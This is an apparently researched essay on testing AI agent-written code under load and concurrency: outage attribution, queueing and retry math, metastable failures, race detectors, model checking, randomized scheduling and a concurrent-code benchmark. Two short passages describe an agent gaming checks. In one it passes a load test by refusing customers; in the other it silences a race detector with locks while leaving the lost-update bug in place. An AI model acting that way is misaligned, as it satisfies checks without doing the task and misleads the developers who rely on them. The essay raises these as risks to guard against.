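In a survey of 300 engineering leaders at large American and British companies, 81% had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools within six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned the survey from the research firm Coleman Parkes, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026).

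Even taken at face value, 81% does not imply that agents' changes often fail. Suppose that a company ships 1,000 agent-written changes in six months and that one in 600 causes an incident. The chance of at least one incident is

1 − (1 − 1/600)^1000 ≈ 81%

A large company would probably report at least one incident linked to human-written code over the same period too.

### Why it is hard to assign blame

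To compare agents with people, researchers have to determine who wrote each change. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues identified agents' work by signs such as a branch name beginning with "codex/" or a line crediting Claude as co-author, and counted the rest as human unless a bot had submitted it. If a developer pasted in an agent's code or removed the credit line, the change was counted as human. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found traceable AI use in only 17% of pull requests in the repositories it covered, while the company that He and colleagues studied labeled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored by April 2026. Hidden AI use in the human group makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

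Many changes have no single author. An agent may write the first version, a developer may rewrite the database call, and another agent may add a retry after a review comment. If the interaction between the retry and the database call causes a double charge, attributing the failure to either the developer or an agent is arbitrary.

System-level failures are especially hard to trace to an agent's change because they need several conditions at once. Suppose the payment service slows down during a sale, and the retries in the stock-reservation change then make it fail. The incident report could reasonably list the payment service's lack of capacity as the cause, and it might not include the agent's change.

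A defect can also cause its first failure after a study has stopped tracking the change. The defect behind the Microsoft 365 outage was in production for more than three months before a particular kind of load triggered it. A study that looked for fixes within two weeks or 30 days would have counted that change as a success. Such a failure is even less likely to show up as a revert, because engineers can seldom undo a months-old change without disrupting later work that depends on it.

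The choice of tasks can bias the results in either direction. Agents will look safe if teams give them routine work and keep payment code for experienced people, and dangerous if teams use them for large features the teams would not otherwise have attempted. He et al. warn that AI-labeled changes in their data may skew toward safer ones. Comparing pull requests of equal length does not solve this, because a change of only a few lines, like the stock-reservation change, can still be risky.

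### A study that could settle it

Random assignment would keep the choice of tasks from biasing the comparison. Several companies could each set aside a pool of comparable tasks that involve shared data or calls to other services. They would randomly assign each task either to a developer working without AI or to an agent supervised by a developer, and review every change the same way. Engineers who did not know who had written a change would then judge whether it had contributed to any incident in the following year.

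Such a study would have to be very large if it relied on real incidents alone. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n ≈ 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

changes. If one human change in 1,000 causes an incident and agents' changes fail twice as often, n is about 23,500.

The study would need far fewer changes if researchers tested the finished changes under harsh conditions. They could run each one in a copy of the production system, increase the traffic, delay or drop replies from other services, and check invariants such as one charge per order. If 10% of human changes and 20% of agents' changes failed these tests, about 200 changes in each group would be enough to detect the difference. Researchers would still need the year of follow-up to learn whether failures in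 the copy predict failures in production.

Finding developers to work without AI may be the hardest part of randomizing who writes the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, only 36 still did so after a model release in February 2026. A company could more easily randomize which checks each change gets. It could run the usual tests on every agent-written change, add a load test for a random half, and count the production failures in each half. Reviewers would then learn how many failures the load test prevents, even if nobody knows whether agents or people write safer code.

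## Testing the change under load

A load test sends software heavy traffic and measures how it performs. A well-designed one could expose all three defects in the stock-reservation change, but even a large company's load tests can leave out the conditions that cause a failure. On November 12, 2026, a Windows update that had passed load tests and run worldwide for more than three months brought down much of Microsoft 365 for almost 24 hours.

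### The Microsoft 365 outage

The failed servers were network gateways, which pass requests to Exchange Online (Microsoft's email service) and many other Microsoft services. In July, Microsoft updated Windows on these servers to fix an earlier problem. The rollout took several weeks and caused no visible trouble, according to Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026). But the update contained a defect that made many threads compete for the same lock. Constantin reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (2026) that this contention exhausted a server's processor and memory.

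According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), its final account of the November 20 incident, three conditions together triggered the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, Microsoft Teams had moved its traffic onto the Exchange gateways, and North American traffic was at its peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have been harmless without the defect. In its preliminary report, Microsoft had put the lost capacity at nearly 14% and attributed it to an unrelated issue from the day before, not maintenance.

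In the roughly 15 hours between Teams' move and the outage, a few servers in some regions began to fail. Whenever a server stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management sent its users to healthy servers, which then failed in the same way. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateways were unresponsive. Another fault made the separations between regions, which should have contained the failure, ineffective. According to Information Age, engineers needed about three hours to establish that the overload came from missing servers, not extra traffic.

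In such a cascade, the remaining servers take on the traffic of those that have failed. With 14% of servers out, each remaining server gets about 16% more traffic, and with 80% out, each gets five times its normal share.

Restarting the servers didn't help, because waiting traffic overloaded them as soon as they came back. The change was months old, so engineers could not simply undo it and instead wrote an update that restored the earlier code. According to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026), they began installing it at 07:20 UTC on November 13, 15 hours into the outage, and brought servers back in batches. The disruption ended at 16:10 UTC, 23 hours and 50 minutes after it began, based on the times in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*.

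Microsoft said it missed the defect because its load testing "tended to focus on weaker hardware with fewer cores", as quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, so a server with more cores can run more threads at once. Office Watch adds that the lab traffic differed from real traffic.

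A weaker machine can pass a load test that a stronger one fails. Suppose each request needs 2 milliseconds of processor time and holds a shared lock for 0.1 milliseconds. The lock then limits any server to 10,000 requests per second. A server with 16 cores has enough processor time for only 8,000, so it never reaches the lock's limit. A server with 64 cores has enough for 32,000, so its threads start to queue for the lock when its processors are less than a third busy. If waiting threads also use processor time or memory, as they did in Microsoft's case, the queue can stop the server altogether.

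Microsoft denied on November 13 that AI agents were involved, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft apologizes for outage affecting Outlook, Teams, and Microsoft 365*. The denial is plausible, but Microsoft issued it before finishing its review, and the same statement blamed a network capacity upgrade instead of the July fix. Whether an agent wrote the defect makes little difference to a tester, because the same load tests would have missed it either way.

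### Why response times rise so suddenly

Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, explains why a service can seem comfortable at one level of traffic and fail at a slightly higher one. Its most general result is Little's law, which holds for any system that keeps up with its work:

L = λW

Here λ is the average rate at which requests arrive, W is the average time each spends in the system, and L is the average number in the system at once. If a shop takes 700 orders per second and each payment takes 200 milliseconds, 140 payments are in progress on average. If payments slow to 2 seconds, that number rises to 1,400. A shop with 500 connections to its payment service would run out, even though its code and number of customers had not changed.

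To predict W, one needs a model of the service. The simplest is a single server that takes requests in order of arrival. Requests arrive at random at an average rate of λ, and the time to process one also varies at random (it follows an exponential distribution). If the server could process μ requests per second when always busy, the average response time, including the wait, is

W = 1/(μ − λ)

The formula divides by the spare capacity, so response times grow without limit as the spare capacity shrinks. With a capacity of 1,000 requests per second, it gives these results:

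| Requests per second | Average response time | Average number in the system | Slower than 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 3.3 ms | 2.3 | practically none |
| 900 | 10 ms | 9 | practically none |
| 950 | 20 ms | 19 | about 4 in a million |
| 990 | 100 ms | 99 | 8% |

Raising the load from 700 to 950 requests per second adds about 17 milliseconds to the response time, which no customer would notice. The next 40 requests per second add 80 milliseconds on average. If callers give up after 250 milliseconds, timeouts are very rare at 950 requests per second but affect one call in twelve at 990.

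The same formula can explain why two individually harmless conditions are dangerous together. With traffic of 700 requests per second and a capacity of 1,000, the response time is 3.3 milliseconds. If capacity falls by 14%, to 860, the response time rises to 6.3 milliseconds. If traffic rises to 850 instead, it is 6.7 milliseconds. A team that tested each condition separately would conclude that the system had ample spare capacity. When both occur at once, the spare capacity is only 10 requests per second, and the response time is 100 milliseconds.

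Real services usually have many servers working in parallel, and their response times stay flat for longer and then rise more abruptly. The model also assumes that capacity stays constant. Microsoft's defect removed capacity as load increased, so its gateways had problems at traffic levels they could have handled if capacity had stayed constant.

### How retries keep an overload going

The stock-reservation change attempts each payment up to three times. Suppose the payment service can handle 1,000 calls per second, the shop sends it 700 orders per second, and each attempt times out after one second. At this load the service has 30% spare capacity.

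If the service pauses for half a second, 350 calls build up. None waits long enough to time out, and the spare capacity clears the backlog in a little over a second.

If the pause instead lasts two seconds, 1,400 orders arrive during it. Those from the first second time out and retry, adding 700 calls, so 2,100 calls are waiting when the service resumes. A new call has to wait 2.1 seconds, but its caller gives up after one. The service still processes the abandoned call, so that work is wasted.

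From then on, every attempt times out and every order produces three calls. The payment service receives 2,100 calls per second but can handle only 1,000, so the queue grows by 1,100 every second. The pause is over and shoppers are ordering at the usual rate, but the service still completes almost no calls in time.

The overload ends by itself only if the order rate falls below about 333 per second, because three times that rate must be under 1,000. Ten seconds of overload adds about 11,000 calls to the backlog. At 300 orders per second, the service has only 100 calls per second of spare capacity, so it needs more than a minute and a half before waits drop below the timeout and the retries stop.

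This calculation assumes that the service handles calls in order of arrival, finishes calls that nobody is waiting for, and loses no shoppers. Some real shoppers would leave, which would reduce the load, but others would reload the page and order again. Each call that nobody is waiting for can also charge the customer's card, so during an overload the double-charge defect could charge the same person three times.

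One possible repair is a retry budget, which limits retries to a small share of first attempts, say 10%. Once retries reach that limit, the shop reports failures to the shopper instead of trying again. Demand then cannot exceed 770 calls per second, and after the same two-second pause, the service clears its backlog in about six or seven seconds. A longer delay between attempts has limited benefit if orders keep arriving, because it postpones the extra calls without reducing their number.

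### Metastable failures

The stuck payment service is a metastable failure, a term that Bronson and colleagues (2021) brought into computing in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*. They call whatever keeps the overload going the "sustaining effect", which here is the retries.

Bronson and colleagues distinguish between a stable state, in which the system recovers unaided, and a vulnerable one, in which it works normally until a large enough trigger occurs. The payment service is stable below about 333 orders per second and vulnerable between 333 and 1,000. A vulnerable system is not overloaded and may run for months without trouble. Many companies choose to operate in this state because a stable system would leave expensive machines idle. To be stable at 700 orders per second with three attempts each, a shop would need a payment service that could handle more than 2,100 attempts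 per second.

In a 2022 study that drew on public incident reports, Huang and colleagues found 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations. At least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade were metastable failures. The study divides both triggers and sustaining effects into those that increase load and those that reduce capacity. Retries increase load. A cache that loses its contents reduces capacity, because every request then goes to a slow database, which becomes too overloaded to answer quickly enough to refill the cache.

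The incident reports show that metastable failures recur in well-run systems, but they can't be used to estimate what share of all failures are metastable, because organizations publish reports mainly about severe failures.

In later theory, the boundary between recovery and collapse is less sharp than the calculation with 333 orders suggests. Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, model a service as a Markov chain, which moves at random between states with known probabilities. In this model, an overloaded service eventually recovers by chance, so the relevant measure is how long that takes. They found that expected recovery times rise steeply as a system's settings approach the metastable range. Testers can use this rise as a warning sign. If recovery from the same two-second pause takes 5 seconds at one traffic level and 60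 seconds at a slightly higher one, the limit is probably close.

The Microsoft outage looks partly metastable. The North American peak, one of its triggers, had passed hours before the service recovered, and waiting traffic kept bringing down restarted servers. But the July defect was in place throughout, and it is unclear whether the servers would have recovered on their own if Teams had moved back and all the capacity had returned. Either way, engineers had to restore the service under far more difficult conditions than those in which it had been running well the day before.

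### When sensible policies interfere

Retries are easy to spot because they are visible in the code, but other sustaining effects arise only when two parts of a system react to each other. Charapko, one of the researchers on the 2022 study, developed a simulator called MESSI to look for such loops. In *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems* (2026), Charapko and two co-authors used it to model the part of a database that decides which requests run and when.

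The simulated database has one queue for short tasks and another for long ones. Each queue has a limited number of tickets, and a task needs one to use a worker thread. Each queue also has its own policy, which adjusts the number of tickets to improve that queue's performance.

Each policy works well alone, but together they can push each other's ticket counts up. When the long queue gets more tickets, more threads compete for the same processor cores, and the short tasks slow down. The policy for short tasks then adds tickets too, and both counts rise until they reach their fixed limits. Meanwhile, the rate at which tasks acquire tickets, which both policies are meant to improve, still looks healthy. A task can take a ticket, work for a millisecond, give the ticket up and rejoin the queue, so the rate can be very high while hardly any task finishes.

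The simulations also showed that a protective measure can prolong an overload. In one case, a burst of traffic immediately triggered admission control, which rejects a share of incoming requests when responses become slow. The database would have absorbed the burst after a short adjustment, but the rejections hid the signal it needed to adjust, so it remained in a less productive state until the traffic fell.

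These results come from a model of one plausible design, so they are evidence that such loops can occur, but not that they are common. A developer might ask an agent to add admission control to a struggling service, and the agent's tests could correctly confirm that the new code rejects requests when responses are slow. But only a test of the whole service under a burst of traffic would reveal that it now recovers more slowly. That test should count finished tasks, because measures of activity can peak when the service is performing worst.

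### Realistic data, traffic and hardware

A load test can give misleading results if its database is too small. Developers often test with a few dozen rows, and at that size a program that reads an entire table seems as fast as one that goes straight to the right row.

*Your LLM Doesn't Write Correct Code. It Writes Plausible Code* (2026) describes a language model's rewrite of the database SQLite in Rust, an extreme example of correct but slow code. The rewrite compiled and passed its tests, but it took about 1,815 milliseconds to do a set of lookups by primary key, the column that identifies each row. SQLite took 0.09 milliseconds, so the rewrite was roughly 20,000 times slower. One cause was that it did not recognize an ordinary key column as the key, so it searched the whole table for each row.

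The tests passed because the lookups returned the right rows. A simple timing comparison with SQLite exposed the problem without heavy traffic or unusual events. Few agent-written changes will be this slow or have an original like SQLite to compare with, but a team can nearly always run the old and new versions of its own code on the same data. The amount of data matters because the time to search a whole table grows with the number of rows. A fault that adds 1 millisecond to a lookup in a table of 10,000 rows could add a second at 10 million.

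The distribution of traffic matters as much as its volume. Suppose a test sends the stock-reservation code 100 orders per second, spread evenly over 10,000 items. Each item gets one order every 100 seconds on average, so the chance that a second order arrives in the 5 milliseconds between reading and writing the stock is 0.005%. If all the orders are for one discounted item, the chance rises to the 39% calculated earlier, and six orders are enough for a 95% chance of at least one overlap. A test with even traffic could therefore run for minutes without losing an update, while a test that imitates a sale would probably lose one within a tenth of a second.

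Code that handles popular items also needs to be tested again after a fix. A natural fix for the lost update is to lock the item's database row until the new count is written. If each reservation holds the lock for 5 milliseconds, the shop can sell at most 200 units of that item per second. But if the agent puts a 300-millisecond payment call inside the locked section, the limit drops to about three per second. Every unit test would still pass, and the stock count would now be correct, but the shop would stall during its next sale.

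Teams often create realistic traffic by recording production requests, removing personal data and replaying the requests. These recordings may become outdated as AI agents replace people as the clients of many systems. According to *A Case for Simulation-Driven Resilience in Agentic Data Systems*, agents retry aggressively, changing the query each time, send bursts of parallel requests, and hold database transactions open while they wait for a language model. The paper cites earlier work in which agents performed about 50 times as many rollbacks, or cancelled sets of database changes, as people did. A shop that expects customers' agents to place orders should therefore also test with traffic that follows these patterns.

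The Microsoft case suggests testing on each kind of server in production, including the newest. Cheaper machines are fine for finding many faults. But a change that passes on a slow machine can still fail on a faster one, because faster parts can send requests to a lock, a database or another service at a rate that slower parts never reach.

### Arrivals that do not wait for replies

Many load-testing tools simulate a fixed number of users, each of whom sends a request, waits for the reply and then sends another. This arrangement, called a closed workload, has the serious weakness that the load falls when the service slows down, whereas real customers would keep arriving. By Little's law, 50 such users send 1,000 requests per second if each reply takes 50 milliseconds, but only 100 per second if each reply takes 500 milliseconds.

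In a closed test with 50 users, no more than 50 requests can be waiting, so a queue of thousands, like the one in the retry example, cannot form. Such a test might run for days against the stock-reservation change without causing a metastable failure.

Waiting for replies also distorts the measurements, an error that the performance engineer Gil Tene named coordinated omission. Suppose a test is meant to send 100 requests per second for 100 seconds. The service normally answers in 1 millisecond, but it freezes once for 10 seconds. A tool that waits for each reply before sending the next request sends about 9,000 requests that take 1 millisecond and one that takes 10 seconds. It reports an average of about 2 milliseconds, with more than 99.9% of requests taking 1 millisecond.

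In real use, about 1,000 more requests would have arrived during the freeze. The first would have waited 10 seconds and the last hardly at all, so their average wait would have been 5 seconds. Over the whole test, the average response time would have been about 500 milliseconds, and one request in a hundred would have taken more than 9 seconds. The tool recorded almost none of this delay because it sent no requests while the service was frozen.

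In an open workload, requests arrive on a schedule whether or not earlier ones have finished. The tester sets the times in advance, preferably at random intervals, and measures each response from its request's scheduled send time, so that the results include any delay caused by the testing machine falling behind. An open workload better imitates a public website, where new customers don't know that earlier ones are waiting. A closed workload can still be right for a system whose callers wait for one response before sending the next request, such as a nightly job that runs on 20 workers.

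Whichever type the tester uses, the tool should send requests to the front of the shop, so that the shop's own code makes the payment calls and the retries. If the tool calls the payment service directly, the agent's retry code never runs.

### Past the limit and back

A common load test raises traffic to the expected peak and checks that responses are fast enough. This is a useful test of capacity, but it would find neither a defect that needs reduced capacity nor an overload that outlasts its trigger. A more demanding procedure for the stock-reservation change is:

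1. Send orders at the normal peak rate until response times settle.
2. Raise the rate in steps until the number of completed orders per second stops increasing, then continue to about twice that rate.
3. Return to the normal peak rate without restarting anything, and measure how long the shop takes to recover.
4. At the normal peak rate, remove some servers for a few minutes and put them back. Then pause the payment service for two seconds and let it resume.
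5. Repeat the pause at several order rates to find the highest rate from which the shop recovers unaided.

Each load step must last long enough for the queue to settle. In the single-server model, this takes a fraction of a second at 700 requests per second but a minute or more at 990. A test that spends 20 seconds on each step can therefore show a healthy response time at a rate the service cannot sustain for several hours.

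When orders arrive faster than the shop can process them, some have to fail, but the rest should still succeed. If a shop with capacity for 1,000 orders per second receives 2,000, it should still complete close to 1,000 and quickly refuse the others. A shop that handles overload badly accepts all 2,000 and completes almost none before customers give up. Response times alone can hide this difference, because refusals are fast. The test should therefore count completed orders. Otherwise, an agent that revises its code until the load test passes might get it to pass by turning customers away.

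The rate found in the last step is the most informative result for the retry defect. With the numbers used earlier, the shop recovers from the two-second pause at 300 orders per second but stays stuck at 400. If the real peak is 700, the change isn't safe to release, however fast it was in the first step. The team can then add a retry budget and run the same test again to check that the shop recovers at 700.

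Tests should also combine the conditions, as happened at Microsoft. Three conditions that can each be present or absent, such as missing servers, redirected traffic and peak demand, make eight combinations, a manageable number of runs. Ten conditions make 1,024, so a team has to choose which to run. Testing every pair of conditions together takes 45 runs and would include the combination of lower capacity and higher traffic in the queueing example. It could still miss a failure like Microsoft's if that failure needed all three conditions at once.

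When each run ends, the tester should stop new orders, let the remaining work finish and check the invariants for stock and charges. Without these checks, a load test of the stock-reservation change could show excellent response times even though the shop sold goods it did not have.

### Cost and blind spots

For a team that rents its servers by the hour, the machines for a load test may cost less than the staff time needed to prepare the data, keep the copy of production up to date and imitate outside services. Running a full-size copy for two hours costs about 0.3% of the monthly server bill. A very large system such as Microsoft's may be too expensive to copy.

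Results from a smaller copy of the system are hard to scale up. In the single-server model, a service with a tenth of the capacity and a tenth of the traffic is equally busy, but its average response time is ten times longer, 33 milliseconds instead of 3.3. A copy with fewer servers also puts less load on the resources they share, so it can hide contention for a database row that would stop the full system. A small copy is more reliable for comparing the old and new versions of the code, if the tester repeats the runs enough times to tell a real difference from noise.

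Outside services are also hard to test under load. A payment company is unlikely to let a shop overload the live payment system until it fails, so the test needs a stand-in with a limited capacity, a queue and realistic delays. The accuracy of the result then depends on the estimate of that capacity. If the team doesn't know the capacity, it can at least run the test with a low estimate and a high one and see whether the decision to release would change.

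Microsoft's experience is also a reason not to rely on gradual release instead of load testing. The July update rolled out over several weeks and then ran everywhere for months, but nobody deliberately combined the risky conditions during that time. Microsoft says those conditions were within the normal range, so a load test that combined them on the newest hardware would have been reasonable, though this is easier to say now that the three conditions are known.

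Heavy traffic is also an inefficient way to find errors that depend on very precise timing. The lost update is easy to trigger because its gap lasts 5 milliseconds. If the gap lasted only 10 nanoseconds, the chance of an overlap at 100 requests per second for the same item would be about one in a million per request. A load test would need roughly three million requests, or more than eight hours, for a 95% chance of producing the error at least once.

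## Searching the orders in which concurrent steps can run

A load test leaves the order of concurrent steps to chance, but testers can control the order with a scheduler that pauses threads at chosen points and picks which one continues. The length of the gap between a read and a write then no longer matters. This method can expose the lost update in the stock-reservation change within four runs. A race detector is a simpler tool that doesn't control the order but reports pairs of steps whose order nothing enforces.

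### Race detectors

Race detectors rely on a relation called "happens before". One step happens before another if the order of instructions within a thread, or synchronization between threads, guarantees that it comes first. If thread A releases a lock and thread B then takes it, everything A did before the release happens before everything B does after taking the lock. Starting a thread creates a similar link, and links can form chains. If no chain connects two steps, they are concurrent, even if one ran a second before the other.

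A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory, at least one of them writes to it, and neither access happens before the other. ThreadSanitizer, a widely used detector, adds code to a program to record its memory accesses and synchronization as it runs. When ThreadSanitizer finds a race, it reports where both accesses occurred. According to LLVM's *ThreadSanitizer* documentation, programs typically run 5 to 15 times slower with the tool and use 5 to 10 times as much memory.

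Companies use such tools on a large scale despite the overhead. The programming language Go comes with a detector based on ThreadSanitizer, and Uber ran it on 46 million lines of code. *A Study of Real-World Data Races in Golang* (2022) reports that Uber's engineers found over 2,000 data races and fixed over 1,000 of them in six months.

A race detector can report a race even when the steps happened to run in a harmless order, so it depends less on luck than an ordinary test does. Adding a pause between the steps doesn't prevent the report, because a pause creates no happens-before link, as the blog post *How the race detector knows* explains. But both accesses to the shared data still have to run. Go's *Data Race Detector* warns that the tool cannot find races in code that a test never executes, and suggests also running it under a realistic workload. The agent's tests for the stock-reservation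 change make one reservation at a time, so the detector would report nothing.

### Lost updates without a data race

Suppose the shop keeps its stock count in memory, and a better test makes the detector report a race between two reservations. An agent could stop the report by making each reservation take a lock to read the count, release it, and take it again to write the new count. The lock orders every access, so no data race remains. But a second reservation can still take the lock between the first one's read and write, and the shop loses an update as before.

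*The race detector found my clever cache* warns against this kind of repair, in which locks around individual accesses silence the report but leave the bug in place. A lost update is a race condition, a fault that depends on timing, and race conditions can occur without data races. Rust's compiler rejects code that could contain data races, but the Rust consultancy corrode points out that race conditions remain possible. Go's memory model guarantees that a program without data races behaves as if its steps ran one at a time in some order, but that order may be one that loses an update.

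A real shop probably keeps its stock count in a database, where a race detector is even less useful. The University of Waterloo's *CS 489 / 698*, a security course, gives the example of two database clients that each read Alice's balance, subtract $100, and write the result back. The balance is outside both programs' memory, so the detector has no conflicting accesses to report. A clean race report is therefore almost no evidence that the stock-reservation change is safe.

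### Trying every order

A tester can find a lost update, with or without a data race, by running the steps in the order that causes it and checking the result. Model checking automates the search for such an order by exploring all the states of a program or design, usually within set bounds. When more than one thread in a Java program could run next, NASA's Java PathFinder tries one, then returns to the same point and tries the others. Microsoft's CHESS reruns the program from the start for each order, and Loom does much the same for Rust programs. Tools for the specification language TLA+ apply a similar search to a design instead of its code.

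The number of orders grows so fast that a complete search soon becomes impossible, a problem known as state-space explosion. Two threads of 100 steps each can interleave in about 9 × 10^58 ways.

Partial-order reduction skips orders that must give the same result as one already covered. If two neighboring steps touch different data, or both only read, swapping them doesn't change the result, so the tool has to run only one of the two orders. In the stock example, two reservations can run in six orders. Counting orders that differ only by a swap of adjacent reads as one leaves four distinct cases, two of which lose an update. If each reservation had ten steps, but only its read and write touched shared data, the same method would reduce 184,756 orders to four.

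Another remedy is to limit preemptions, in which the scheduler interrupts a thread that could have continued. CHESS tries schedules with few preemptions first. Two threads of 10 steps each have only two schedules with no preemption, since one thread must finish before the other starts. With one preemption, either thread can go first and stop after any of its first nine steps, which adds 18 schedules. Allowing a second preemption adds 9 × 9 × 2 = 162, for a total of 182.

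If a search finishes without finding a failure, no order within its bounds makes that test fail. A search that runs out of time covers only the orders it tried. Even a finished search doesn't cover inputs that the test didn't use.

### Why small bounds find most known bugs

Bounds are useful only if real bugs fall within them, and most known ones seem to. *Learning from Mistakes* (Lu, Park and colleagues, 2008) examined 105 concurrency bugs from MySQL, Apache, Mozilla and OpenOffice, including 31 deadlocks. For 96% of the bugs, forcing a certain order between two threads was enough to trigger the failure every time. For 92%, ordering at most four memory accesses was enough. Of the non-deadlock bugs, 66% involved only one variable.

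*A Comprehensive Study of Concurrency Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (Gong, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in very different software. Of 200 bugs in the core of the Linux operating system, 98.5% could be triggered with one or two threads. However, 27.5% appeared only when a particular interrupt, such as a signal from a device, arrived at the wrong moment. A tool that controls only threads would miss these bugs, however many schedules it tried.

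Both studies searched developers' records for keywords such as "deadlock" and "race" and kept bugs that people had already diagnosed. Lu and colleagues also required a clear description of the cause. A bug that needs five threads and a dozen ordered steps is less likely to be diagnosed and clearly described, so the true share of complicated bugs may be higher. The figures also apply only once a test has brought the program to a state in which the bug can occur. Still, they are good evidence for testing two or three threads thoroughly before trying 20.

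### Random schedules with a guarantee

Random scheduling suits programs that are too large to search completely, but the obvious method, choosing the next thread at random at every step, can perform very badly. If a bug appears only when one thread completes 20 steps before the other takes its first, a scheduler that flips a coin at every step will produce that order about once in a million runs.

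*A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs* (Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, 2010) introduced probabilistic concurrency testing (PCT), which makes far fewer random choices. PCT relies on a bug's depth, d, the smallest number of ordering constraints needed to trigger it. The bug in the coin-flip example has depth 1, while the lost update has depth 2 because each reservation must read the stock before the other writes it.

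For a program with at most n threads and k steps in total, PCT works as follows:

1. Give each thread a random priority.
2. Choose d − 1 of the k steps at random. At each chosen step, give the thread that is about to run a lower priority than any thread had at the start.
3. At every step, run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something.

Each run then finds a bug of depth d with a probability of at least

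1/(n × k^(d−1))

A bug of depth 1 in a program with two threads therefore appears in at least half of the runs. If two reservations take 100 steps in total, the guarantee for the lost update is 1/(2 × 100) = 1/200 per run, and the chance that 1,000 runs find it is at least

1 − (1 − 1/200)^1000 ≈ 99.3%

The true chance of losing the update is higher than the guarantee. Whichever reservation starts first, the update is lost if PCT lowers that reservation's priority between its read and its write. Even if only one of the 100 steps falls in that interval, this happens in 1% of runs. The guarantee is half as large because it also covers bugs that appear only when a particular one of the two threads goes first.

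Each extra ordering constraint divides the guarantee by k, so a bug of depth 3 in the same program has a guarantee of 1/20,000 per run, or about 5% over 1,000 runs. A large k also weakens the guarantee, so the implementation by Burckhardt and colleagues counts only synchronization operations, such as taking a lock, instead of every instruction.

They ran PCT and a stress test, which relies on heavy load and chance, a million times each on six programs with known bugs. They also tried inserting random pauses. These are the shares of runs that found the bug in four of the programs:

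| Program | Stress test | Random pauses | PCT | PCT's guaranteed minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barnes (physics simulation) | 0.7% | 1.0% | 49% | 50% |
| PBZIP2 (file compression) | 0 | 0 | 70% | 0.01% |
| Work-stealing queue | 0 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Dryad (data processing) | 0 | 0 | 16% | 0.002% |

PCT fell slightly short of its guarantee on Barnes because the implementation adjusts priorities to keep threads from waiting forever.

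The evidence that PCT beats CHESS is weaker. PCT found the queue bug on its sixth run, while CHESS needed about 200 runs. But finding it that early was lucky, since PCT's measured rate of finding the bug was 0.2% per run, which implies 500 runs on average. PCT's advantage on Dryad is more convincing, because its rate of 16% there implies about six runs on average, compared with about 1,000 for CHESS.

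Amazon's Shuttle library offers PCT for Rust, and Lockstep offers it for Elixir. A developer can replay a failing run from its seed, the number that determines all its random choices, as long as nothing outside the scheduler's control differs between runs.

### The stock reservation under a checker

To check the stock-reservation change, a tester can write a test that starts with one unit in stock and runs two reservations, A and B, in separate threads. The test replaces the payment service with a stand-in that always succeeds, and the database with one that carries out each read or write as a single step and lets the scheduler switch threads before each step. When both threads finish, the test checks that units sold plus units in stock equal one.

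With at most one preemption, there are only four schedules to try. In two of them, one reservation finishes before the other starts, and the test passes. The other two fail. In this one, the scheduler interrupts A just before its write:

| Step | Reservation A | Reservation B | Units in stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads 1 and finds that a unit is left | | 1 |
| 2 | | Reads 1 and finds that a unit is left | 1 |
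| 3 | | Writes 0 and charges the customer | 0 |
| 4 | Writes 0 and charges the customer | | 0 |

The shop has sold two units and has none in stock, so the total is two instead of one. This trace is far more useful to a developer or an agent than a report that the shop occasionally oversells, because it shows the gap and they can replay it.

Locking the read and the write separately satisfied the race detector, but it would fail here with the same trace. A sound repair replaces both steps with a single database statement that reduces the count by one only if a unit is left. The code must then check whether the statement changed anything and refuse the purchase if it didn't. With this repair, only two orders of execution remain. Either A gets the unit and the shop refuses B, or B gets it and the shop refuses A, and the test passes in both cases.

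A version that holds a lock in the program's memory from the read to the write would also pass. But if the shop runs the program on two servers, each server has its own lock, and two customers can again buy the same unit. A test that runs only one copy of the program can't expose this failure, but a simulation of several machines can. The checker would also pass a version that holds the lock during the payment call, which limits the shop to about three sales of an item per second.

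The search can also miss failures if the real database lets two statements overlap in ways that the database stand-in does not. Because the payment stand-in always replies, the search cannot expose the double charge.

### How well models write concurrent code

Few coding benchmarks use a checker of this kind. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) uses one to test language models on writing complete concurrent programs in Java. It has 43 tasks from a standard textbook. To make memorized answers less useful, the researchers had Google's Gemini write variants of these tasks and kept 72 after checking them by hand, for a total of 115 problems.

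The researchers wrote a reference solution for each textbook task. Each prompt fixed a small number of threads and repetitions so that Java PathFinder could explore the resulting program. The tool searched to ten times the depth of the reference solution, with a time limit. A program passed if it compiled and started more than one thread, and if the search reported no data race, deadlock, uncaught exception or other error.

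The researchers tested 23 models. The table gives results for six of them, with error counts from the first attempt:

| Model | Passed on first attempt | Passed within three attempts | Data races | Deadlocks | Uncaught exceptions | Checker stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 91% | 6 | 2 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 68% | 79% | 7 | 5 | 9 | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66% | 74% | 5 | 6 | 14 | 3 |
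| GPT-4o | 60% | 83% | 7 | 1 | 9 | 1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50% | 62% | 9 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 3% | 12% | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The weakest models mostly failed because their programs didn't compile. GPT-5, Claude and Gemini had almost no such failures, so their errors are more informative about concurrency. The exact counts may be unreliable, because the paper's figures are inconsistent. For example, its deadlock counts for individual models sum to 47, but it gives a total of 68.

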